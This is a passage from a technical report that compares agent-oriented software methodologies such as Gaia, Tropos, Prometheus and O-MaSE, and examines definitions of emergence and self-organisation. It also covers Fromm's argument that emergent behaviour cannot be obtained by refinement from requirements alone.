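The phases in this table follow Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández, who counted a methodology as covering a phase if it had at least one activity in that phase. They did not assess MASSIVE, so its phases come from the classification by Cernuzzi and colleagues. "Concept" is the early check on whether a project is viable.

| Methodology | Phases covered | Central notion | Roles and organisation | Fixed at design time | Tools |
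|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia | requirements, design | an organisation of roles | role schemas, organisational rules and an explicit structure | roles, rules and structure | none at first; Gaia4E from 2009 |
| MaSE | requirements, design, implementation | goals assigned to roles | a role model; the structure follows from who talks to whom | goals, roles and the roles of each agent class (O-MaSE agents can change roles) | agentTool with the Spin model checker, later agentTool III |
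| Tropos | requirements, design, implementation, testing | stakeholders' goals and dependencies | actors that depend on one another | each actor's goals and the possible ways of reaching them | TAOM4E for modelling, T-Tool and GR-Tool for analysing goals, eCAT for testing |
| Prometheus | concept, requirements, design, implementation, testing | plans and events inside BDI agents | functionalities, later called roles, grouped into agent types; no separate model of the organisation | agent types, protocols and plans | Prometheus Design Tool, JACK |
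| MASSIVE | analysis, design, implementation, testing, deployment | seven views of one system | a role view and a society view | the contents of the views, until the next cycle revises them | none listed in the comparisons below |
| ADELFE | concept, requirements, design, implementation | cooperation between agents | agents form and change their organisation as they run | the agents and their rules for cooperating | OpenTool for design, MAY for prototypes, and a tool that checks whether a project needs an adaptive system |

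### Grading by checklist

Most comparisons use feature analysis, in which an evaluator lists features and grades each methodology on them. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Agent-Oriented Methodologies*, Sturm and Shehory (2004) graded Gaia, Tropos and MaSE under four headings: concepts, notation, development process, and pragmatics (practical matters such as tools and training). They found several areas that needed improvement and declined to say which methodology was the right one.

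Dam and Winikoff (2004), in *Comparing agent-oriented methodologies*, used nearly the same headings for MaSE, Prometheus and Tropos. To make the grades more objective, they also sent a questionnaire to the methodologies' creators and tried the methodologies in an experiment. Winikoff co-created Prometheus, so he was helping to judge his own methodology.

*A Feature Analysis Framework for Evaluating Multi-agent System Development Methodologies* (Tran, Low and Williams, 2003) has the longest list of criteria, with 51 in four groups: process, techniques, models and "supportive features", such as tools or support for agents with conflicting goals. One criterion is which development steps a methodology supports, and the paper includes a list of 25 standard steps for this. *Comparison of Ten Agent-Oriented Methodologies* (Tran and Low, 2005) grades the ten methodologies in the handbook *Agent-oriented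 methodologies*, which include all six covered here except MASSIVE. It concludes that the best methodology depends on the application, since different features are important for each one.

That is sensible if the grades are reliable and distinguish the methodologies. The PosoMAS team used Tran and Low's criteria in 2013 and 2014 to compare seven processes, four of which matter here. Of 19 standard steps, O-MaSE fully covers eleven, Prometheus and Gaia eight each, and Tropos seven. These totals hide differences that a team would need to know about. Gaia gets full marks for specifying the organisation and none for the agents' beliefs and plans, while Prometheus gets the reverse. In the main table, 10 of the 34 rows have the same answer for all seven processes, so they cannot help anyone choose. For example, all seven support autonomy, and none supports mobile agents (programs that move from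 one computer to another).

### How far the grades agree

Graders differ in how strict they are. In *Using a Two-Way Balanced Incomplete Block Design* (2007), Parandoosh and Kaviani compared MaSE, Prometheus, Tropos and Gaia and tried to account for this statistically. In this kind of design, each judge grades only some of the items, and every pair of items has the same number of judges in common. With four methodologies, six judges could grade two each, so that every pair had one judge. A judge who marks everything low then lowers both scores in the pair, but the difference between them remains.

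All four methodologies did reasonably well on autonomy and on responding to events, but Tropos did not seem easy to use and Gaia ranked low on expressiveness. None helped with estimating costs. The study's design cannot correct a mistake that all the judges share, such as relying on the same outdated description.

Some grades contradict each other. Parandoosh and Kaviani found that only Prometheus and MaSE have techniques and tools for keeping the models consistent, whereas the PosoMAS tables have a "yes" for consistency for all seven processes, including Gaia and Tropos. In the same tables, Prometheus gets no credit for identifying the system's goals or its roles, although its creators had published designs with a diagram for each. The PosoMAS team took its grades for Prometheus from work published in 2005, so they may have been out of date.

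The lists of phases differ too:

| Methodology | Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández | PosoMAS |
|---|---|---|
| Gaia | requirements, design | analysis, design |
| MaSE or O-MaSE | requirements, design, implementation | analysis, design |
| Tropos | requirements, design, implementation, testing | requirements, analysis, design, implementation, testing |
| Prometheus | concept, requirements, design, implementation, testing | analysis, design |
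| INGENIAS | concept, requirements, design, implementation, testing, installation, maintenance | analysis, design, implementation, deployment |

Much of this disagreement comes from definitions, such as whether analysis counts as a phase. The disagreement over INGENIAS may have a different cause, because Gómez-Sanz helped create it. His survey with Fuentes-Fernández credits INGENIAS with seven of nine possible phases, the most of any methodology it covers, while the PosoMAS team, who had no part in creating INGENIAS, found no testing or maintenance in it. Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández may know their own methodology better, and they cite papers on testing that an outsider could miss. But the tables don't show whether their rating was well informed or generous.

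The comparative studies could also overlook features of other researchers' methodologies. They report that developers who use Tropos have to turn the design into code entirely by hand, yet by 2009 the Tropos team had described a tool that generates skeleton code for BDI agents directly from the goal model.

### Three expert teams and one conference

*Using three AOSE toolkits to develop a sample design* (DeLoach, Padgham and colleagues, 2009) is the most detailed comparison of the methodologies in use. It compares three designs for a conference management system from a 2007 workshop in Hawaii, where the developers of Tropos, Prometheus and O-MaSE each used their own methodology and tool.

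One requirement shows how the methodologies differ. Someone has to assign papers to reviewers before anyone can collect the reviews.

- In Tropos, the designers write this as a formula in a logic for statements about time, and a model checker can test the design against it.
- In O-MaSE, they draw it as arrows between goals. Each assignment creates a new goal, to review those papers, and the goal of selecting papers waits until all the reviewing goals are complete.
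- In Prometheus, it is the order of steps in a scenario, which does not rule out other orders.

DeLoach and colleagues judge the Tropos formulas to be more expressive and the O-MaSE arrows much simpler to use.

The methodologies also give the same words different meanings. An actor in Tropos has its own goals, while in Prometheus and O-MaSE an actor is anything that will interact with the system from outside, and the goals belong to the system. A role in Prometheus and O-MaSE is a piece of an agent's job, whereas Tropos designers use "role" and "agent" interchangeably.

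The designs fall into two types. The Tropos and Prometheus teams divided the work by subject, with managers for papers, reviews and the proceedings, and left the human reviewers outside the system. The O-MaSE team modelled the people, with agents for the chair, the committee members and the referees, plus a database agent. In the Prometheus design, a single plan reads the databases of reviewers and papers and makes the assignments. In the O-MaSE design, the human chair chooses the reviewers with the help of an agent, and each referee's agent can accept or decline. None of the three designs has reviewer agents that bargain with one another, but the brief did not ask for this, so we can conclude little about whether the methodologies would allow it.

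The Prometheus team noticed only during detailed design that a reviewer must be able to reject a paper because of a conflict of interest. When they added this, their tool copied the new input into the earlier diagrams, and the team connected it to the right agent, scenario and role. Prometheus supports this kind of rework well.

DeLoach and colleagues conclude that the three methodologies address largely the same design questions. They did not time the teams, count errors or run the finished systems against each other. The conference example was also an easy test, because researchers had used it since 1998. The brief came from a paper in which DeLoach had already used it, so at least one team knew the problem well before it started.

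### Why nobody has run a proper trial

The PosoMAS team calls the results of such case studies "anecdotal evidence at best". If three teams each use the methodology they know, nobody can separate the effect of the methodology from that of the team. If one team uses several methodologies, as Al-Hashel, Balachandran and Sharma did in *A comparison of three agent-oriented software development methodologies*, it understands the problem better by the third attempt. Ideally, several teams would build the same system in parallel, and the study would compare the time and money each spent. The PosoMAS team considers a fair version impossible, because no one can assemble three teams with the same knowledge, dedication and leadership.

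An experiment comparing methodologies does not need identical teams. If enough teams are assigned at random, the differences between them average out, as they do between patients in medical trials. Sixty small teams of students, twenty per methodology, could give a usable answer about small systems. The main obstacles are the expense and the doubt over whether results from students would hold for professionals on a large project.

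Researchers have run smaller trials on parts of a methodology. According to DeLoach and colleagues, a thorough user study found that the Prometheus debugger substantially helped users find errors. Morandini ran an experiment to test whether people could understand the modelling concepts in Tropos4AS. Each study compared working with one aid to working without it, which is much easier than comparing whole methodologies.

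### Emergence in the comparisons

None of the 51 criteria in Tran and colleagues concerns emergence, though two items come near it. "Dynamic structure" covers whether the system can reconfigure itself when agents appear or disappear during a run. "Specify group behavior" is one of the 25 standard steps, but it requires the designer to specify in advance what the group will do. The step is missing from the later list of 19, perhaps because Tran and Low merged it with the step on organisational structure.

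Tran and colleagues derived their standard steps from existing methodologies, among them Gaia, MaSE, Prometheus and MASSIVE, which helps to explain the gap. The list therefore measures how closely a methodology resembles the others. If none of them has a step for obtaining useful emergent behaviour, the list will not have one either, and a methodology that had one would get no credit for it.

The PosoMAS tables come slightly closer to covering emergence. The team explains "dynamic structure" as support for self-organisation, meaning that the system changes its own structure while it runs. O-MaSE gets a "yes" and Prometheus a "no", and neither Gaia nor Tropos gets a "yes". This row is not a score for emergence, because an O-MaSE system reorganises itself by central calculation, as in the battlefield example. The row covers whether the structure changes, but not whether the change arises from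 local interactions.

ADELFE would be the obvious candidate for a "yes" on both counts, but the PosoMAS team left it out. Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández included it and praise its low-effort check on whether a problem suits an adaptive system. They graded its phases, tools and notation, but not the behaviour of systems built with it.

The most relevant item in any of these comparisons is a tool that the O-MaSE team was developing in 2009. A model checker would calculate "predictive metrics" to show a designer how a system was likely to behave at run time. The team had defined measures of the system's flexibility and of each goal's importance to the whole. Such a tool could show that a system would fail if one agent dropped out. It would not find good bargaining rules, and its predictions would hold only under the assumptions the designer entered.

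### Use in industry

The 2005 AgentLink roadmap, a report on the prospects of agent technology, named the lack of mature methodologies as the main obstacle to the technology's adoption. Ten years later, Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández still found no real uptake in industry and judged that no existing methodology was complete, mature or highly effective.

Scale is a large part of the problem with case studies of agent methodologies. By one account, most involve a few people for some months, while an industrial software project can employ tens or hundreds of people full time. A methodology's process matters most when many people have to coordinate over years. Small case studies also leave out maintenance, where most of the money goes. At a 2012 meeting at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, researchers and company staff agreed that they did not yet understand the whole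 life of an agent system after delivery. Without that understanding, nobody can tell a customer what it will cost to keep such a system running.

They also concluded, more bluntly, that clients do not care whether a method is agent-oriented as long as the product works at an acceptable price. In 2005, Gómez-Sanz and colleagues had estimated the costs of agent-oriented and object-oriented development, using data from real work for the research arm of the Spanish telephone company Telefónica. Agent-oriented development came out cheaper, but the team considered the result preliminary and wanted larger projects to confirm it.

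The industrial project that Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández describe most fully used none of the six methodologies. In that project, Danny Weyns worked with the company Egemin between 2004 and 2007 on decentralised software for moving loads around sites such as warehouses. The project adapted established methods from the Software Engineering Institute, an American research centre, and one lesson was to integrate agent methods with mainstream practice. Michael Georgeff, who had helped develop BDI agents, likewise argued in 2009 that agent concepts should extend the methods companies already use rather than replace them.

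The evidence for the six methodologies themselves is mostly a list of applications. Developers used MaSE to design a team of search-and-rescue robots, and Tropos for the Trentino website and a system that assesses the care needs of older people. Parandoosh and Kaviani could not tell from the replies to their questionnaire how much each methodology had been used beyond student projects and demonstrations. Research projects still use some of them, such as the 2025 irrigation system, which used Prometheus. These applications show that people can build something with a methodology, but not that they would have done worse without it.

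### Language-model agents

The 2025 research roadmap and *4D-ARE* disagree about whether the methodologies are still useful for language-model agents. The comparative studies cannot settle this, because the latest dates from 2015 and all of them evaluate methods for agents whose behaviour programmers wrote by hand.

The grades for roles and protocols probably carry over best to language-model agents, while a high grade for modelling beliefs and plans matters much less. In a BDI reviewer agent, the limit of six papers is a condition in the code. A language-model agent whose prompt sets the same limit will usually keep to it, but the prompt can't guarantee this. The limit therefore has to go into the software around the agent, much as Zambonelli and colleagues wanted to enforce organisational rules in the medium that carries the messages. None of the six methodologies has a step for writing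 a prompt, choosing a model or testing how reliably the model keeps to its role, so a developer who followed one would still lack guidance on much of the work.

Language models could also make the missing trial practical. A researcher could have the same coding agent build the conference system fifty times with each methodology's manual and fifty times with no manual, then measure how evenly the finished systems spread the reviews. Every run would start with the same knowledge, which would remove the PosoMAS team's main objection. The results would apply to language models following manuals, and people might get different results with the same manuals.

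## What emergence and self-organisation mean

To score a methodology on emergence, evaluators need a definition that leads them all to the same result. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed many definitions, and some authors use "emergence" and "self-organisation" as synonyms. The two often occur together, but a system can have either without the other.

### Two working definitions

*Emergence Versus Self-Organisation* (De Wolf and Holvoet, 2005) reviews the literature on complex systems and builds working definitions of emergence and self-organisation from the features that most authors mention. By its definition, a system shows emergence if it has "coherent emergents at the macro-level" that arise dynamically from interactions between the parts at the micro-level and are novel compared with those parts.

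| Term | Meaning | Example from the conference |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | the result: a property, behaviour, structure or pattern | an even spread of reviews |
| Macro-level and micro-level | the system as a whole, and its individual parts | all the reviewers, and one reviewer agent |
| Coherent | the parts form a whole that keeps its identity over time | the spread stays even while papers change hands |
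| Dynamically | the result appears as the system runs | the spread was uneven at first |
| Interactions | the parts affect one another, and do not just run side by side | agents offer, refuse and exchange papers |
| Novel | no part has an explicit representation of the result | no agent has a record of everyone's workload |

De Wolf and Holvoet hold that the behaviour of the whole is implicit in the parts, provided that one studies them in their surroundings and does not take the system apart. A designer can therefore understand an emergent result completely, even though it is novel. But novelty rules out central control, since an agent that directed the whole system would need a plan of it. (ADELFE's developers have a related definition, based on whether the code depends on knowledge of the overall function.) De Wolf and Holvoet also expect an emergent result to survive the loss of any one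 part, as a traffic jam does when a car leaves it.

They define self-organisation as a dynamic and adaptive process "where systems acquire and maintain structure themselves, without external control". A system acquires structure by becoming more ordered over time, and maintains it by adapting when something changes. It can take in data from outside, but not instructions. A computer that sets up the drivers for a newly plugged-in device organises itself in this sense, but one whose user has to install them does not.

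In the conference example, the news that ten reviewers have dropped out is data, while a list from the human chair reassigning their papers is an instruction. If one counts the chair as part of the system, however, the instruction comes from inside. Whether this counts as self-organisation therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019) attributes the difficulty of defining self-organisation formally to disagreement over what counts as a system, as organisation and as "self".

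*Self-Organisation and Emergence in MAS* (multi-agent systems), by Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos (2006), reports definitions of strong and weak self-organising systems. A strong one changes its organisation without any explicit central control, internal or external, while a weak one relies on an internal controller or planner to make the change. O-MaSE's battlefield system, with its Organization Master, is a weak one.

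### Weak emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau defines emergence by how one can find out what the whole will do. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, considers a system whose parts change according to a known rule. A state of the whole is weakly emergent if one can derive it from that rule and the external conditions, "but only by simulation". The external conditions are the starting state and, in systems that are open or partly random, whatever later comes in from outside or happens by chance. Simulating means applying the rule step by step. ("Weak" has a different sense here from its sense in "weak self-organisation".)

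Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours were alive, and a living cell survives if two or three were. One pattern of five living cells, the glider, returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. Another pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and throws off gliders. The only known way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps.

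On this definition, emergence does not depend on anyone's ignorance. Bedau argues that even a calculator of unlimited power would have to go through the steps, only faster. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection that the definition is about knowledge after all. A drawback of the definition is that people can rarely prove that no shortcut exists. Bedau says he knows of no such proof for the R pentomino, and treats the claim as one that evidence can support. There is a proof, however, that no algorithm can determine for every possible pattern whether it will ever settle down.

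Bedau contrasts weak emergence with strong emergence, in which the whole has causal powers that do not come from the activity of its parts. He calls this "uncomfortably like magic" and finds little sign that scientists use it. A software designer can leave it aside, because everything a program does comes from its code and its inputs.

### Definitions for engineers

Deguet, Magnin and Demazeau (2007), in *Emergence and Software development*, wanted to know what definitions of emergence imply for people who build software. They chose five that differ from one another:

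- Bonabeau and Dessalles use detectors, devices that answer yes or no about a system. Emergence occurs when a new detector switches on and the system becomes simpler to describe. At the conference, "everyone has five or six papers" would replace a list of 110 workloads.
- The emergence test involves a designer and an observer, who may be the same person. The designer describes local interactions in one language, and the observer, who knows the design, describes the running system in another. Emergence occurs if the link between the two is not obvious and the observer is surprised.
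- Darley compares two amounts of computation for a system of size $n$: $s(n)$ for the best simulation and $u(n)$ for a prediction from deeper understanding. The system is emergent if $u(n) \geq s(n)$, so that understanding saves no work.
- Sawyer requires the whole to influence the parts. A data structure outside the agents represents the emergent result, and each agent keeps its own, slightly different, version of it.
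- Kubik compares what the parts can do together with what they can do separately. If $L(P_i)$ is the set of configurations that the rules of part $i$ produce, emergence occurs when $L(\bigcup_i P_i)$ contains configurations that are missing when one superimposes the separate sets $L(P_i)$.

These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions because Sawyer requires the agents to represent the result, while De Wolf and Holvoet require them not to. Giving every reviewer agent a summary of everyone's workload would help meet Sawyer's definition but rule out emergence under De Wolf and Holvoet's.

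Kubik's definition matters most in practice because developers usually test small pieces of code before larger ones. If a behaviour appears only when the parts run together, developers learn little about it by testing the parts separately. Deguet and colleagues conclude, much as Fromm does, that ordinary development, which relies on predicting results from code, does not suit emergent systems.

### Surprise as a criterion

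Surprise is the deciding criterion in the emergence test. *Varieties of Emergence* likewise counts a phenomenon as weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. Bedau uses the term "weakly emergent" in a different sense.

If emergence depends on surprise, an effect can stop being emergent once it is familiar. Ferris points out in *Emergence as a Subject of Research, Research Methods, and Engineering Knowledge* that an unexpected effect counts as emergent when a builder first assembles a system, but not when the builder assembles a second copy. The first team of Steels's rock-collecting robots to form a trail would therefore show emergence, but an identical team a week later would not. Axelsson (2022) notes in *What Systems Engineers Should Know About Emergence* that someone who has never seen a phenomenon may still anticipate it because others have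 described it.

Surprise is a poor criterion for emergence because a designer needs one that stays the same across the requirements, the design and the finished system. Under this criterion, an even spread of reviews that a designer deliberately produced could not count as emergent, because the designer would expect it. The criterion would also include ordinary mistakes. If a programmer types a limit of 60 papers instead of 6, the result may astonish everyone, but it is a fault in one agent. Rushby raises this doubt about system failures in the talk *Emergent Misbehavior*, on a slide that reads "Emergent or just unexpected?"

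Ferris proposes calling a characteristic emergent if it arises when elements are assembled into a system and no element has it alone. This definition is stable and neutral between good and bad effects, but very broad. It would count a watch's timekeeping as emergent, since none of the wheels keeps time alone, and almost every machine would have emergent characteristics.

Ronald and Sipper devised the emergence test with Mathieu Capcarrère. In *Surprise versus unsurprise* (2001), they acknowledge that surprise can fade, and ask how hard it is for the observer to understand how the design produces the behaviour. They imagine an engineer who uses simulated evolution to produce a cleaning robot. In tests it clears 72% of the litter, and the engineer cannot fully explain how. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise", because the engineer expects the robot to work but does not understand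 why it does. They advise reviewing the testing of such products far more strictly than usual, so surprise is useful as a warning even though it does not work as a definition of emergence.

### Five cases

The table applies the stricter definitions to five cases.

| Case | Emergence (De Wolf and Holvoet) | Self-organisation | Weak emergence (Bedau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants form a trail to food | yes | yes | probably |
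| A glider crosses an empty grid | yes | no | no |
| The chair's agent assigns papers | no | weak, if it repairs the assignment itself | possibly |
| Reviewer agents even out their workloads by bargaining | yes | yes, if they recover from changes | depends on the rules |
| Two agents wait for each other forever | yes, but a marginal case | no | usually not |

Ants returning from food lay a trail of pheromone, a scented chemical, which other ants follow and strengthen, as Steels's robots do with crumbs. No ant has a map of the trail, but the trail they make together steers each of them. Old trails evaporate, so the colony can switch routes when the food moves. A trail's exact route depends on many chance encounters, so simulation is probably the only way to derive it.

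In the Game of Life, a glider keeps its shape as it travels, although no cell moves and no cell's rule mentions gliders. This is emergence without self-organisation, because the glider does not become more ordered and cannot repair itself after a collision. De Wolf and Holvoet's example of this is the volume of a gas, which results from forces between particles while the amount of order stays the same. A lone glider's path is not weakly emergent, since anyone who has worked through four steps can predict its position at any later time. Whether a random pattern will produce a glider within a hundred steps is usually weakly emergent, because one has to run it to find out.

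The chair's agent shows the reverse, self-organisation without emergence, if it notices when reviewers drop out and reassigns their papers without human help. The system maintains its own structure, but one agent holds the whole assignment, so nothing about the assignment is novel. The assignment may still count as emergent under Bedau's definition, because if the agent's procedure is complicated enough, running it may be the only way to learn which assignment it produces. Bedau accepts that weak emergence is common and often uninteresting, so his definition alone cannot identify the designs that distribute control.

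Bargaining can go either way on Bedau's definition. Suppose that an agent hands over a paper only to a reviewer who has at least two fewer papers, and that there are no conflicts of interest. When an agent with $a$ papers gives one to an agent with $b$, the sum of the squares of all the workloads changes by

$$(a-1)^2 + (b+1)^2 - a^2 - b^2 = 2(b-a+1) \leq -2$$

The sum of the squared workloads falls by at least 2 with each transfer and cannot fall below zero, so the transfers must stop. If every agent can reach every other, the transfers stop only when no two workloads differ by more than one. With 600 reviews and 110 reviewers, 50 reviewers end up with six papers and 60 with five. If 100 reviewers start with six papers and ten with none, the sum falls from 3,600 to 3,300, so there are at most 150 transfers.

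The even spread is emergent by De Wolf and Holvoet's definition because no agent represents it. It is not weakly emergent, because a few lines of algebra predict it. This kind of emergence is the most convenient for a designer, who gets both distributed control and a guarantee. Conflicts of interest weaken the guarantee. The transfers still stop, but the spread may be uneven, and the developer would probably have to run the agents to find out how uneven.

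In the last case, two full reviewer agents want to exchange papers, but neither will release its paper until the replacement arrives. Both wait until the deadline. Neither program contains an instruction to wait forever, and the deadlock persists once it begins, so it meets the definition of emergence. It is a marginal case because it disappears if either agent withdraws, whereas a traffic jam would survive one car leaving. A developer can find the deadlock by reading the two programs together. In larger systems, engineers can sometimes rule out deadlock by checking small groups of components instead of every state of the whole system.

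In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, Mogul expects unwanted emergent behaviour to become more common as software grows and is distributed across more locations. A methodology that only produced emergence would therefore not be useful.

### Four questions for a methodology

Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues write that engineers need a way to define a global goal and design local behaviours from which it emerges, and that verifying the result is difficult without simulation. This and the cases above suggest four questions.

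1. Can the developer state the wanted overall behaviour as a requirement? "Every reviewer ends up with five or six papers" would do, because it concerns all the agents at once and anyone can check it. "The agents cooperate well" would not. The requirement must also leave the means open, since a procedure for reaching the result would have to go into some agent.

2. Does the method explain how to find local rules that produce this behaviour? Deguet and colleagues suggest three approaches: imitating a system already known for emergence, such as an ant colony, adjusting the program after each run, and building a system that adapts itself. A method deserves credit if it tells the developer what to try next when the result is wrong. Advice to experiment adds nothing to what Steels did without a methodology.

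3. Can the organisation change at run time? The glider shows that emergence does not need this, but a conference that loses ten reviewers does. De Wolf and Holvoet argue that in very complex systems, designers cannot impose a suitable structure in advance. As O-MaSE shows, a "yes" here is not evidence of emergence.

4. Does the developer check the result at the level of the whole system? The two deadlocked agents each follow their own rules perfectly, so tests of single agents would pass them. The developer needs either a proof, as with the workloads, or many runs of all the agents together, with different starting assignments and different people dropping out. Runs give only statistical confidence. If 100 independent runs all end well, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 3%.

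## The argument that designed systems cannot have emergent behaviour

*On Engineering and Emergence*, by the computer scientist Jochen Fromm, examines whether anyone can engineer a system that organises itself. Fromm lists the same six methodologies that this report covers and doubts that developers can obtain emergent behaviour with them. His case has four steps:

1. Engineers impose a purpose and an organisation on a system from outside, whereas emergent behaviour and self-organisation come from within it.
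2. Agent methodologies require the developer to fix roles and structures at design time.
3. Nobody can deduce emergent behaviour from the parts without running them.
4. Developers therefore cannot obtain it by refinement from requirements alone, meaning by adding detail to the requirements until they have a program.

The fourth step is narrower than the claim that a designed system cannot have emergent behaviour, which Fromm does not make. In *Types and Forms of Emergence*, he includes "intentional and predictable emergence in machines" among his types, and he thinks engineers can build self-organising systems if they work by experiment, as scientists do.

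### A purpose imposed from outside

Fromm illustrates the first step with a blinker, a row of three live cells in the Game of Life that flips between horizontal and vertical. A cell can belong to a blinker for a long time and then, after a glider hits the blinker, stay live or dead for good. An ant may be a soldier, a nest builder or an explorer, depending on the situation. Engineers, in contrast, assemble parts that each have a known job.

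In these examples, the parts have no fixed function, but the whole can still have a purpose. Steels gave his robots the purpose of bringing back rock samples, but each robot lays a trail at one moment and follows one at another. The goal that every reviewer ends up with five or six papers is of the same kind, because it constrains only the outcome.

Imposing an organisation looks more like a contradiction, but an imposed rule can help a system organise itself. Fromm quotes Bruce Edmonds, a researcher in social simulation, who wrote that engineering a system will constrain "(as well as enable)" the self-organisation that can occur. The words in brackets weaken the argument's first step. In the bargaining example, an agent may hand a paper only to a reviewer who has at least two fewer. The developer imposes this rule from outside, and it makes the workloads even out. Without it, agents could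 pass papers around until the deadline.

Fromm is right that an autonomous agent may act against the interests of the system. If reviewer agents are free to refuse any paper, they might all refuse the same dull one, whatever goal the developer has set for the system. The more freedom the agents have, the less the developer can guarantee that the system will meet its goal.

### Structures fixed at design time

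The second step fairly describes most of the six methodologies, but not all agent systems. O-MaSE agents can change roles, though a central calculation usually assigns the roles. In the factories that Jennings describes, the agents do more of the organising themselves. The agents for the parts of a product form a team as the parts move along the line, and the team negotiates with the next machine as a single unit. If a machine ruins one part, the remaining members negotiate for a replacement. The agents determine which teams exist, using protocols for joining and replacing that the developer wrote.

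The second step would count against emergence only if emergence needed a changing organisation. Fromm's account implies that it does, because he treats "emergence" and "self-organisation" as interchangeable. De Wolf and Holvoet's definitions allow emergence without such change. The 110 bargaining reviewers keep the same role and the same relation to one another throughout, and the even spread of work still emerges.

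Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues argue, more relevantly, that current methodologies let developers define the behaviour of the whole only when it is a function of the behaviour of the parts. For example, a developer can specify the total number of reviews by giving each agent a number to write, but an even spread that depends on who exchanged papers with whom cannot be divided among the agents in this way.

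### Predicting the whole from the parts

The third step is true by definition of Bedau's weak emergence, but not of everything that De Wolf and Holvoet call emergent. A few lines of algebra were enough to predict the even spread of reviews. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues describe mobile objects that arrange themselves in a circle, using a method that they say works only for simple stable patterns. A simple procedure finds the objects' centre of gravity and sends it to all of them, and each object moves until it is a set distance from that point, so the designer knows the result in advance.

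The Game of Life shows how prediction can fail even when the rule is simple. A tempting shortcut is to ignore the positions of the cells and track only the proportion $p$ that are alive. If living cells were scattered independently at random, the proportion one step later would be

$$p' = 56p^3(1-p)^6 + 28p^3(1-p)^6 + 56p^4(1-p)^5$$

The first term covers dead cells with exactly three living neighbours (there are 56 ways to choose three neighbours out of eight). The second and third cover living cells with two or three. If half the grid is alive at the start, applying the formula repeatedly brings $p$ to about 37%. In simulations that start from a random grid, $p$ settles at about 3%. The formula fails because the rule produces clusters and empty areas, so whether one cell is alive soon depends on whether its neighbours are.

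Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, found the same pattern with more careful models. Models of the whole grid predicted its large-scale properties easily, but only after he had fitted them to simulation data. A model built up from the cells failed to predict those properties.

Having to run a system to see how it behaves is less of an obstacle for a software developer than for an engineer building a bridge, because programs are easy to run. Fromm also points out that a designer does not need to predict everything. Forecasters can predict tomorrow's weather and the general character of a season, but not much in between. Similarly, a designer needs to know what kinds of pattern can appear, but not when and where each one will.

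Simulation also has a limit. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) notes that each simulation of a robot swarm covers only one instance of the swarm's behaviour. Similarly, if the organisers get good results from a hundred runs with ten dropouts, they still do not know what happens with thirty dropouts.

### From a pattern back to its rules

Simulation takes a developer from rules to behaviour. A designer who starts with the wanted behaviour has to go the other way, which mathematicians call an inverse problem. Fromm's example is a picture of a fern devised by the mathematician Michael Barnsley. The fern is a fractal, an image made up of smaller copies of itself. Fromm's simplified version needs three functions, each of which shrinks, turns and shifts a picture. The fern $F$ is the image for which

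$$F = f_1(F) \cup f_2(F) \cup f_3(F)$$

The whole fern consists of three smaller ferns: the two lowest fronds and everything above them. To draw it, we apply the three functions to a picture, combine the three results, and repeat with the combined picture. The fern appears whatever picture we start with.

Someone who has only the picture has to find the functions by splitting the image into copies of itself, preferably as few as possible. If the functions are linear, one can then work out each of them by measuring distances and angles. Otherwise, measuring is not enough. Fromm calls the general problem "NP-complete", though the 1997 paper he cites is titled *Optimal Fractal Coding is NP-hard*. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Critics called Barnsley's own procedure the "graduate student algorithm" because it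 amounted to leaving a student with a computer until the student had solved the problem.

The hardness result applies to finding the best possible set of functions. Programs that compress photographs with fractals need only a good set, although Fromm notes that they are often slow and have no general advantage over other methods.

The designer of a fractal can also tell a nearly correct rule from a bad one before drawing anything, which the designer of an agent system usually cannot do. Barnsley's collage theorem states that if the shrunken copies of a picture cover it with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and every function shrinks distances to at most a fraction $s$ of their length, the finished fractal differs from the picture by at most $\varepsilon/(1-s)$. With $s = 0.5$ and an error of 1 mm, the final image is off by at most 2 mm. No such theorem covers bargaining agents in general,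 and a small change to their rules, such as a shorter time limit for replies, may change the overall result a great deal.

Trying every rule is feasible only in very small systems. In the simplest one-dimensional automata, each cell has two states, and its next state depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. That gives eight situations and $2^8 = 256$ possible rules, of which Fromm estimates that 2–5% produce really complex behaviour. On a grid like that of the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends on nine cells, which gives 512 situations and $2^{512}$ rules, or about $10^{154}$.

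Some researchers have found partial methods for deriving rules from a desired pattern. Turner, Stepney and Polack, in *Rule Migration*, let the designer describe moving objects and then translate that description into an automaton whose cells follow only local rules. Their worked example is a random walk in two dimensions, which is much simpler than a conference. Weeks, in *Neutral Emergence and Coarse Graining Cellular Automata*, developed a score for how well a simplified description fits an automaton's detailed behaviour, and used it to search automatically for such descriptions and later for specific desired ones.

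### The limits of formal design

Edmonds and Bryson (2004), in *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods*, reach a conclusion close to Fromm's fourth step by a different argument. They prove that no program can take every formal specification and produce a program that meets it, even if the specifications are limited to those that some program can meet.

Edmonds and Bryson's proof rests on Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. They consider a limited version of that question, restricted to programs and inputs numbered up to $n$. For every $n$, a program containing a finite table of yes and no answers solves this version. Any specification language that can express basic arithmetic can also specify that program. Suppose a universal translator could turn specifications into programs that meet them.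 To find out whether program $x$ stops on input $y$, one could set $n$ to the larger of the two numbers, translate the specification for $n$, and run the resulting program. This would solve Turing's problem, so no such translator exists.

A similar proof shows that no program can check every program against every specification. With such a checker, one could test the possible tables of size $n$ in turn until it accepted one, and again read the answer from that table.

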